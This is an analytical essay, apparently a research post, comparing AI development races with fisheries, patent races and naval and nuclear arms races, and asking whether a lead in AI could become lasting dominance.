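If total spending is X and a player's own spending is xᵢ, one more unit raises that player's chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X². Players stop adding to their spending when that gain, multiplied by the prize V, falls to 1. If all n players are alike, each spends (n − 1)V/n². For a prize of 100, two players spend 25 each, or 50 in total, and ten players spend 9 each, or 90 in total. Each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of winning, the same chance they would have had if they had all agreed to spend almost nothing.

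This is the formula for the open fishery, where an owner with xᵢ of the X boats earns (xᵢ/X) · f(X) − c · xᵢ, except that the contest replaces the catch f(X) with a constant V and sets the cost of a boat at 1. A Tullock contest is therefore a fishery that yields the same catch however many boats go out. A fishery with a total catch limit comes close to this. In the earlier example with a limit of 96, boats kept joining until their costs had used up the full 96. The regulator had fixed the total catch but not each boat's share, which turned a depletion race into a contest for a fixed prize. Haddock argues more generally that when extra effort cannot produce more units in total, people use it to reach the units before somebody else does.

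A sole owner of that fishery would still want eight boats, because boats produce fish. In a pure Tullock contest, effort produces nothing and all the spending is waste. Patent races lie between these cases. In the model that Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, introduced, a company's research spending xᵢ gives it a chance hᵢ of success in each period, and the chances of all the companies add up to H. The expected profit works out at

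V · hᵢ/(r + H) − xᵢ

This is the same formula as for the raffle, except for the interest rate r in the denominator. The r appears because more research by anyone brings the discovery forward, and an earlier discovery is worth more, so some of the spending is useful. Loury still found that the companies together invest more than would be best, because each ignores that its own success makes the others' work worthless.

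### A lottery for the prize or a slice of it

The fraction xᵢ/X is a share of the catch in the fishery and a chance of winning everything in the contest. A risk-neutral player, who values a 50% chance of 100 as much as a certain 50, will spend the same amount whether the prize is raffled off whole or divided in proportion to spending.

This weakens the argument against using fishing and oil as precedents for AI. The main prize of an AI race may well be indivisible, but that does not by itself make the incentive to race stronger than in fishing, or rule out a remedy like the quota. Fixing each player's chance of winning in advance, for instance by drawing lots, would stop the rush just as well as fixing each owner's share, as long as everyone had to accept the result. If AI races are harder to stop than fishing races, the reason must be something other than indivisibility.

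Decisiveness is one candidate. It measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning, and economists represent it with an exponent m:

chance of winning = xᵢᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ)

The raffle is the case where m is 1. The table shows the chance of winning for a player who spends 10 percent more than a single rival.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 55% |
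| 10 | 72% |
| 50 | 99% |

Two equal players competing for a prize of 100 each spend 25m when m is at most 2. At m = 2, their combined spending equals the prize. Above 2, no fixed amount is safe, because a rival could profit by spending slightly more. The players must therefore randomize how much they spend, and on average they still spend the full 100 between them.

Fishing has low decisiveness, since a boat with 10 percent more gear catches roughly 10 percent more fish. A race in which the first to arrive takes everything has very high decisiveness unless luck matters a lot. A race for an indivisible prize can therefore be mild if luck matters enough, and a race for a divisible prize can be fierce if the biggest spender gets nearly all of it.

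The more decisive a contest is, the more total spending also falls when one player has a clear advantage. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one player and only 50 to the other. In a raffle they spend 33 in total, compared with 50 if it were worth 100 to both. If the higher spender always wins, two players who both value the prize at 100 spend its full value on average. With the unequal values, that average total drops to 37.5, because the weaker player often gives up.

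Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, compared three ways of awarding a prize in a laboratory experiment. Participants competed in pairs for 100 units of experimental money. Each chose an effort level, with higher effort costing more, and the experimenters multiplied it by a random number to represent luck. Under the first rule, the better performer took the whole prize. Under the second, a lottery weighted by performance picked the winner. Under the third, the players split the prize in proportion to performance. The table gives the theoretical predictions for risk-neutral players.

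| | Effort, little luck | Profit, little luck | Effort, much luck | Profit, much luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer takes all | 70.7 | 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Lottery | 34.6 | 38.0 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| Proportional split | 34.6 | 38.0 | 31.1 | 40.3 |

As predicted, participants worked hardest when the better performer took everything. They typically overspent in both the lottery and the split. Contrary to the prediction, they spent more in the lottery, which left them with lower and more unequal profits. Cason and colleagues also found that participants who disliked risk worked less and those who valued winning for its own sake worked more. Both traits had less influence when the players split the prize.

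Dividing a prize thus calms a race between real people somewhat, even where in theory it should not matter. But the experiment involved modest sums of money, and a government that regarded second place as a catastrophe might respond to risk by spending more to avoid losing rather than by holding back.

A lottery for the prize also stops being equivalent to dividing it when winning brings power. Thompson and Kuhn found that winners of patent races go on to do more follow-on research than losers, and that their research stays closer to the subject of the patent, so the prize includes an advantage in later races. Two equal companies that split such a prize start the next race level, but a lottery puts one of them ahead. If a lead keeps growing, half of it may be worth much less than half of V, so the formula no longer applies because it values a share xᵢ/X at that fraction of V. A patent winner's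 advantage is limited because patents expire and courts still have authority over their owners. People who expect AI systems to build their own successors fear a lead without such limits.

### Invention as a fishing ground

The economist Yoram Barzel argued in 1968 that inventions can arrive too soon. If demand for an invention is growing, an inventor with no rivals would wait until it paid well, but one with rivals has to start as soon as the project breaks even, or someone else will. Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, took up Barzel's comparison of technological information with fisheries, public roads, and pools of oil and water. Kitch wrote that people will deplete a resource too quickly if the first taker owns what he or she takes and nobody can keep others out.

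The comparison is right about the wasted effort, but "deplete" is misleading. The supply of unclaimed ideas shrinks, but using an idea doesn't wear it out and claiming it early doesn't damage it. These inventors are racing to claim a stock under Lueck's distinction, like settlers racing for land.

Kitch also thought invention was worse than fishing in one way, because competitors' efforts can be hidden. Anyone thinking of joining a fishery can count the boats, and an absence of boats is a sign that the fish have gone. But a company can investigate a technical possibility in secret and fail, and the next company, unaware of the failure, may pay to repeat it.

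Unlike a race to fish, a race to invent can benefit the public. Abramowicz's *Patent Auctions* points out that Barzel's result assumed inventors collect the full value of their inventions to society, which Barzel himself called a "quite strong" assumption. They usually collect much less. Doraszelski's *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2008) cites a study of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return was 56 percent a year for society and 25 percent for the innovator. When so much of the benefit goes to others, inventors without rivals may start too late, and a race corrects some of that delay. Whether to slow a prize race therefore depends on whether outsiders gain or lose when the prize arrives early. They usually gain when a new drug arrives early, but they might lose heavily if the technology could cause a catastrophe.

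### Early and broad claims

According to Lueck, when people compete to claim a whole asset, the law tends to award it at the point where the claimants differ most. That is usually early, when one of them has found something and the rest have barely begun. Kitch argued that patents work this way and compared them with mining claims in the American West. A prospector who found traces of ore on the surface could stake a claim without showing that a mine would be profitable, then dig without fear of rivals. Oil did not fit this system because it usually left no such traces, so searchers had to drill expensive wells before they could claim anything. In 1920 Congress solved the problem by letting the government lease exclusive rights before drilling began.

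A patented invention likewise has to work, but it doesn't have to work well. The inventor of xerography could claim the process when it made only poor copies, and anyone who later built a much better machine on the same principle would have infringed the patent. Kitch found that patentable versions often came many years before a commercial product. The automatic transmission, for example, was patentable in 1904 but had no commercial product until 1937. In the meantime, the patent owner can coordinate further work, share results with partners and warn others off lines of research that someone has already explored.

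The main objection, from the economists Donald McFetridge and Douglas Smith, is that granting a claim early only moves the race to an earlier stage, because people will race to produce the first rough working version if it wins them everything. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, accepts that rivalry continues but argues that it does some good. Patents last for a fixed period, so when inventors race to claim sooner, their rights also expire sooner, and everyone can then use the invention free of charge. Duffy likens this to companies bidding for a local monopoly by offering customers better terms.

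Abramowicz replies that the race may not end when somebody gets a patent, because other companies can look for a different way of doing the same thing unless the patent is broad enough to cover the alternatives. But the legal scholar Robert Merges and the economist Richard Nelson, writing about broad patents, doubted that a company with sole control of a field would develop it as energetically or creatively as one with competitors. Golden (2025), in *Patents' "Self-Consistency" Question*, also finds that the racing model lends some support to narrower eligibility and more tailored remedies, which would make it harder for the owner of a minor advance to block everyone else or demand payment from them.

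### Rights that expire and rewards for the loser

A smaller prize weakens a race. In Lueck's example, a claimant who keeps the land forever claims it thirty years too early. If the title instead lapsed after 25.5 years and the land then passed to the public, racers would claim in year 53.6, the best date. They would still make no profit, but the land's net value of 103 would go to the public instead of being lost. A title of only 20 years would delay the claim too long, until about year 60.

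Haddock sees wasteful racing as the real reason to limit the life of a patent. Without any patent, few people would pay for research that others could copy, but a permanent patent would attract so much racing that the invention's whole value would be wasted. The ideal term lies in between and differs for each invention. Since officials rarely know the costs and benefits in advance, Haddock doubts that the uniform term, then 17 years, was right for many inventions. The remedy also relies on courts to stop enforcing a patent when it expires, and they could not end a technological lead in the same way.

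A government can also shrink the gap between first and second place. In Doraszelski's model, two identical companies work towards the same invention, and each one's chance of succeeding at any moment depends on its effort. If the winner gets everything, each puts in almost twice the effort that would be best for them jointly. Their expected combined profit is 56 percent of the prize's value, compared with 63 percent if they coordinated.

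If the loser can copy the invention immediately and earn as much as the winner, the preemption race becomes a waiting game. Each company prefers to let the other do the work, and effort falls to little more than half the best level. Between this extreme and winner-take-all, some division of the prize leads the companies to choose the best level of effort without any agreement. With Doraszelski's numbers, that division is about 69 percent for the winner and 31 percent for the loser. Cutting the prize roughly in half and giving the loser nothing would produce the same effort but leave both companies poorer.

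A loser's reward therefore doesn't have to equal the winner's or be part of the prize. It could be a cash payment, as long as someone can make it and the companies believe it will arrive. Patent law partly provides such a reward by letting rivals imitate some of what the winner has done.

The two-company case may also be too simple, because with ten companies a large second prize can start a race for second place. *Choosing your own luck* restates a theorem by Fang, Noe and Strack about contests in which the highest effort wins the best prize. Making the prizes more equal lowers average effort if each extra unit of effort costs less than the one before, but raises it if each extra unit costs more. Speeding up research often makes it more expensive, so several consolation prizes could intensify a crowded race.

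*Publish or Perish* criticizes the usual models of patent races, in which the loser accepts defeat and drops out. A company that is about to lose can publish its own findings, which may make the invention unpatentable. The threat to publish gives the weaker side bargaining power before the race is over. Its value depends on the prize being a legal right that publication can defeat. Publishing the methods behind an AI system might narrow a leader's advantage, but it would also help everyone else build that system sooner.

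### Auctioning the right to develop

Barzel suggested in a footnote that a government could grant or auction monopoly rights over potential inventions before anyone started work. In Lueck's example, bidders would pay up to 103 today for the sole right to claim the land. The winner would wait until year 53.6, because no rival could claim the land first. The government would receive the value that the race would otherwise have destroyed. Haddock points out that the United States does roughly this with minerals on its continental shelf. Haddock prefers this approach to taxing away the gains from early claims, which would require officials to know exactly how fast each asset was growing in value.

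Kitch thought patents made more sense than auctions because inventors have a reason to identify and define what they want to own. Haddock agrees that an auction requires the seller to describe what is for sale. Nobody in the eighteenth century could have auctioned the radio spectrum, because nobody had imagined it. Abramowicz answers that a government could auction whole fields, such as nanotechnology, without knowing what inventions they would contain. It could even choose the bidder who promised to spend the most on research or charge the lowest prices, instead of the one who offered the most cash.

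Abramowicz nevertheless concludes that patent races are probably the better system in general, because governments would find it hard to choose which fields to sell and when. A more modest proposal is to auction places in the race. The economists Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee showed that a government holding a research competition, for example to design a fighter jet, should under certain conditions admit only the two companies willing to pay the most to enter. This could reduce spending on the race. In a Tullock contest for a prize of 100, ten equal players spend 90 in total, while two spend 50, although those two still have a strong incentive to race each other.

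An auction also needs a seller whose ownership everybody accepts. Haddock notes that if a government can enrich itself by taking ownership of an unclaimed resource, other governments will compete to take it first. The race then resumes between states, and the strongest wins, even if another arrived first. The United States can sell drilling rights on its continental shelf because other countries accept that it owns them, but no state has a comparable claim to a future lead in AI.

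## Arms races: when what counts is the gap between rivals

Races for land and patents end when somebody makes a valid claim. An arms race may never end, because each side wants to be strong relative to the other, and the other can always build more. The American nuclear stockpile grew to a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, without winning the contest with the Soviet Union.

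Fear of falling behind can keep such a race going even where a lead is worth little. A 1903 British army memorandum discussed building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If both countries built, Britain would have "spent a good deal of money" and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so the memorandum favoured building. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes the memorandum and notes that it omits the possibility that neither country would build.

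An arms race is a competition in which each side values its strength mainly in relation to its rival's. A patent race has a known prize, and a court protects the winner. In a depletion race, each side wants the product itself, so a halibut crew with a guaranteed catch can sell it even if the neighbours have one just as large. In an arms race, an equal gain by the rival cancels one's own.

### The security dilemma

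Suppose two states must each decide whether to build ten warships at a cost of 2 per ship. A state loses 3 in security for every ship by which it trails its rival. The table compares the outcomes when a state gains 3 for every ship by which it leads and when it gains only 1. Each cell lists both states' payoffs, with the builder's first if only one state builds.

| | A lead is worth 3 per ship | A lead is worth 1 per ship |
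|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One builds, one holds back | 10, −30 | −10, −30 |
| Both build | −20, −20 | −20, −20 |

The left-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by building whether its rival holds back (10 rather than 0) or builds (−20 rather than −30). After ten ships, each state still gains by building another, because every additional ship brings a benefit of 3 for a cost of 2. Neither has a reason to stop until ships become more expensive or the money runs out.

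The right-hand column is a stag hunt, a game named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Both states likewise most prefer mutual restraint, because the burden of gaining a lead outweighs its benefit. But a state that expects its rival to build will build too, because a payoff of −20 is better than −30.

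As long as a state loses more by falling behind than by keeping up, the game depends on the value of a lead. It is a prisoner's dilemma if a state gains more from a lead than it gives up to get it, and a stag hunt if it gains less. In act65's table, the ranking for AGI was a prisoner's dilemma and the one for long-run fishing was a stag hunt.

A stag hunt can still end badly if being caught unarmed would be bad enough. With the numbers above, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If the loss for each ship of disadvantage were 11 instead of 3, the state would need to be more than 90 percent sure, even though a lead would be worth no more than before. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Britain needed a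 large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies. Half a century later, American supporters of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb warned that if the Soviet Union got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

The two games call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, reassurance may be enough. Jervis recommends inspections and splitting a large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can check that the other has kept its word before risking more. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a state would take advantage of a rival it trusted completely, so something has to deter cheating. If the two sides expect to deal with each other indefinitely, the prospect of losing future cooperation can do this, but only if they can tell cooperation from cheating. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985)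 lists this ability among the conditions that make cooperation more likely.

Governments often misjudge which game they are in. Jervis describes how British leaders in the 1930s assumed that Hitler had limited grievances and that they could reassure him. US Secretary of State Dean Acheson made nearly the opposite assumption in 1949, when he told senators that only an aggressor had reason to fear NATO. A third game, Chicken, arises if arming on both sides would be so ruinous that each would rather give way than let it happen. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will never back down.

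*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that neither game usually explains well why states find it hard to cooperate. States arm gradually, watching each other and bargaining as they go, rather than choosing once whether to arm. What they can see and how quickly they can react may matter more than how they rank the game's four outcomes. Two attempts to stop an arms race, one over battleships and one over atomic bombs, differed greatly in both respects.

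### A quota for battleships

In February 1922, five naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that limited their capital ships, the largest warships of the time. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) capped each country's total tonnage.

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
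| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

For the three largest navies, both columns follow the ratio 5:5:3. Like a fishing quota, the ratio gave each party a share, but these shares set relative strength, while a share of the halibut catch is worth having for the fish. If every country had cut its fleet in half, the ratio would have stayed the same and all of them would have saved money. But Japan could not move closer to the United States without the United States losing part of its lead. The five navies could not all gain on one another, the way fishing boats can all catch more when a stock recovers.

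Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the three powers also agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, though Hawaii was exempt. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes the American and British pledge as what Japan got in return for its lower ratio. An American fleet crossing the ocean would have had no new base near Japan for repairs, so a Japanese fleet three-fifths as large could still defend its home waters.

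An unrestricted race would also have gone badly for Japan. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan began the negotiations with 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States but an economy 18 percent as large. The treaty let it keep 60 percent of the American tonnage. The treaty also saved the Americans money. The United States had to abandon 13 unfinished capital ships and Japan had to abandon six, although each country could turn two ships into aircraft carriers.

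The limits on capital ships held for more than a decade without any international inspectors. The treaty measured each ship in tons of 2,240 pounds, with the ship fully manned and equipped but without its fuel. Each government had to tell the others when it laid down and completed a new ship, and how large the ship would be. The treaty also listed by name the ships each country could keep, and specified which guns, engines and armour to remove from the rest.

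Cheating on the treaty would have been slow and gained little. The treaty's building schedule allowed about three years from laying a keel to finishing a ship. One extra ship of the maximum size, 35,000 tons, would have raised Japan's tonnage from 60 to 67 percent of the American total. That would have mattered, but the United States would have had years to notice and respond. Jervis argues more generally that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, so it need not arm out of suspicion.

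With no new battleships to build, navies put more effort into cruisers. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, so the main powers built them to the maximum size. Similarly, when regulators limited the number of fishing boats, owners bought bigger engines. Aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less also did not count toward the treaty's carrier totals. When it ratified the treaty, France declared that the ratios did not reflect each country's maritime interests and could not extend to other kinds of ship.

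A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed part of this gap by setting totals for American, British and Japanese cruisers. As NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows, the treaty also extended the halt on new capital ships until the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy. But each limit on another kind of ship led to another argument about Japan's share.

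Many Japanese officers had never accepted permanent second place. The "big navy" faction thought war with the United States was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible. By the mid-1930s its view had prevailed, and Japan demanded the same limits as Britain and the United States. Both refused, because an equal Japanese fleet concentrated in one ocean would be stronger there than fleets that had to cover several. No ratio could have given both sides what they now thought they needed. In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The next treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, names the United States, France and the British Empire in its opening, but not Japan.

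Jervis writes that leaders who want to keep the peace "cannot bind themselves and their successors" to that policy. No authority stood above the five navies, so Japan could give two years' notice and then build warships without limit. The ratio therefore lasted only as long as each of the main powers preferred it to a race. An Alaskan skipper who thinks a quota too small cannot withdraw from it in this way.

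### Four years of monopoly

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from the first atomic test, on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet one, on August 29, 1949. American officials had very different expectations of how long it would last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that two senior science advisers warned as early as September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. In 1948, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet test surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

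The atomic monopoly gave the United States less power than its leaders had hoped. Zaidi and Dafoe report that US Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a plan for international control in late 1945 after realizing that the bomb was not helping in negotiations with Moscow. One reason was that the arsenal was tiny. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that in 1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen of the metal cores needed for a bomb, while planners would soon estimate that they needed about 400 bombs. President Truman reportedly "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true figure in 1947. The stockpile passed 100 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

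A commenter on the forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that the United States probably did have a decisive advantage and could have stopped the Soviet bomb, but chose not to press it. This cannot be tested. An attack with so few bombs might have failed to end Soviet resistance, and the Soviet army could have struck back in Europe. Still, the large American lead in technology did not automatically become lasting dominance. To make it last, the United States would have had to build more bombs and the means to deliver them, and be willing to threaten or start a war before the Soviet Union caught up.

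The Soviet success did not immediately produce a stable balance. The United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. Each lead had proved temporary, but both sides kept building because they feared the other would gain the next one.

### Who gives up what first

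In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch offered the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission a plan to prevent this race. Like the unitization of an oil field, it would put the most dangerous activities under one operator, rather than give each country a share of the bombs. An international authority would run the plants, control uranium supplies and inspect everything else. It would spread its plants around the world so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed, a rationale given in the earlier American report on which Baruch based his plan.

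Oil companies in a unit keep drawing income from their shares while the operator works, but the atomic plan asked each side to give up something before it could be sure of anything in return. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working. Under the plan, no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment for a violation. Baruch said that a country ready to give up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

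The Soviet Union, however, would have to reveal its uranium deposits early. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what it wanted and then abandon the process with its bombs intact. Henry Wallace, then the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that under the plan it would have to show both at once. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, keep the veto and punish violators under their own laws. The American ambassador in Moscow, in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), called this disingenuous and said the basic issue was inspection.

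Whichever country went first would therefore be exposed. If the United States destroyed its bombs before inspectors had access, the Soviet Union might build its own in secret. If the Soviet Union opened its mines and factories first, it might reveal targets to the American air force. Jervis's advice to proceed in small steps was hard to follow because a country can rebuild a bomb it has dismantled, but it can't make the location of its uranium secret again.

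The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *1946: Creating the Postwar World* (1946). The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and better sequencing might not have saved it. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later recollection that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb and had understood that Truman would not either. If Gromyko was right, each leader preferred having the bomb to a world where nobody had it, and reassurance alone could not have produced a deal.

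Zaidi and Dafoe likewise conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, including conflicts over Europe and Iran. They add that even with friendlier leaders, inspections thorough enough to rule out a secret bomb would have exposed so much of the Soviet Union that its government would have felt in danger. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. The much weaker atomic agency that the United Nations created in 1957 limited the spread of weapons but did not take over existing arsenals.

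### Counting ships and counting AI

Rivals can agree on their relative strength under some conditions. In 1922 they could count each other's capital ships, and one hidden ship would not have decided a war. In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, neither side could verify what the other was doing, and a few secret bombs might have mattered a great deal. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the international authority's plants could make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Once both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, a few hidden warheads mattered much less.

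These conditions allow some restraint even in a race over relative position, although the argument against the fishing and oil precedents seems to rule it out. Two AI developers could in principle agree to move more slowly while staying level or keeping a fixed gap, without having to divide a final prize. But each would need to be able to measure the other's position and catch up in time if the other cheated.

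AI makes measurement harder. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are intertwined and often look identical. Inspectors would have to examine a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to tonnage, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But a better algorithm can produce a more capable system on the same chips, and a finished model is far easier to copy than a battleship.

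A breach of an AI agreement could also matter sooner. The naval powers would have had about three years to respond after a rival laid a new keel. If AI systems speed up the building of their successors, as Amodei thinks they already do, a developer that broke an agreement might turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one before anyone could prove it had cheated. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas they see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop being useful. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

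Nuclear weapons might limit how much a country could lose by falling behind in AI. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that advanced AI would let one nuclear power safely disarm another. If governments shared his doubt, they could risk trusting an imperfect agreement a little longer, as the battleship powers did. But Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do, even when they are wrong. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might attack while it still had one.

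## Is there a decisive AI advantage to be won?

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI usually fears that the lead could become permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote his definition, which requires a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough "to achieve complete world domination".

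A decisive advantage is a demanding standard. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it depends on what everyone else has, so a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating rivals may also be much harder than threatening to destroy them, because the dominant power might need to be safe from attack itself. When only America had the atomic bomb, it could destroy cities, but the Soviet Union still built its own bomb.

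The premise that an AI race has one winner depends on there being a decisive advantage to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a definite goal, which is why people don't speak of a race for GDP. If the leader in AI could not dominate the other countries combined, they might catch up later, and coming second would be far less frightening.

### Commercial, technical and military prizes

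People who talk about winning the AI race may mean commercial leadership, a lasting technical lead, or military and political dominance. A company or country could win one of these without the others.

A company gains commercial leadership by releasing the best product first, then spending the revenue on more chips and staff. It keeps that leadership if customers find it hard to leave. The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that customers do in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). AI products have few network effects, so they don't gain much usefulness as more people join, as a telephone system does. Many users choose by price, speed or reliability and don't always want the most capable model. Arbel and Tokson concede that both sides have strong arguments. But several companies can sell AI at once, so this prize divides into market shares much as a catch divides among boats.

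A lasting technical lead means that rivals can't match the best system for years. Arbel and Tokson point to such leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest circuits on computer chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and practical know-how that outsiders can't easily learn from the finished product. An AI developer might secure a similar lead if its systems sped up its own research and it kept the results to itself. Rivals would catch up by copying, stealing or rediscovering its methods.

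Better AI gives a country military or political dominance only if the country can turn it into power over others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several possible routes, including cyberattacks, mass persuasion and an economy staffed by AI workers. It also lists open questions about them, such as how capable the AI would have to be and whether other countries could still retaliate. The first country to gain dominance could keep it by preventing anyone else from building a comparable system. Rivals could escape it by building one anyway, or by keeping weapons that better AI cannot neutralize.

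The advantage from winning can be large or small. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between countries, represents it by a number from 0, where coming first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes all. This is separate from decisiveness, the effect of a small lead on the chance of winning, so a few days' lead could decide a race even if winning brings only a modest advantage.

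### How a lead of months could become dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive prize in 2024. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, quotes him on superintelligence: "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". The argument is that AI systems will take over much of the work of AI research. Whoever reaches that point first would then improve faster than everyone else, so a lead of a few months would grow into a large gap in ability. The leader would use that gap to stop its rivals.

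The gap in ability can grow even if the leader gets no further ahead in time. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many AI tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose one developer follows exactly the same path as another, three months behind.

| Pace of progress | Points gained in a year | Gap between the two |
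|---|---|---|
| The recent trend | 14 | 3.5 |
| Twice as fast | 28 | 7 |
| Ten times as fast | 140 | 35 |

A 35-point gap is about the difference between GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and the best public models of November 2026. If progress were ten times as fast as it has been recently, a developer three months behind would be competing using technology as outdated as models more than a year and a half old are today.

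Yet in every row, the follower reaches each level three months after the leader, however fast both are moving. Faster research thus gives the leader a brief period of great superiority. To make that superiority last, the leader has to use the time to delay or stop the follower.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the leader could use threats or military action to shut down every other AI program and so make its own dominance permanent. Aschenbrenner hoped instead that the United States would offer China and others a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. A comfortable lead would also let the Americans slow down at the most dangerous stage and spend the time on safety. On this view, a country that cares about safety has even more reason to get ahead early.

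The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more cautious case in comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. Christiano thought a sudden change in what counts as valuable was a more realistic path. If the capacity for AI research quickly became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent.

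Christiano considered this unlikely and thought that clearer warnings would make it less so. Leading AI companies now have far more than a billion dollars, so they would have less distance to cover. They also attract far more attention from governments, which makes a complete surprise harder.

### Copying and theft

A follower has an easier task than a pioneer, partly because it knows what works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead may help competitors keep up.

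Developers can also learn directly from a rival's product through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced distillation campaigns to three Chinese companies, which used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

A state could go further and steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, where only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced government. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that any quick fix would get them to four or five.

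Some of these routes would close in a secretive race. Distillation needs access to the leader's model, and competitors can learn what is possible from a release like o1 only if the leader makes one. A developer that kept its best system for its own research would close off both routes. Spies could still steal the system, which might give a rival equal software, but a rival with fewer chips could run fewer copies and so do less research with them.

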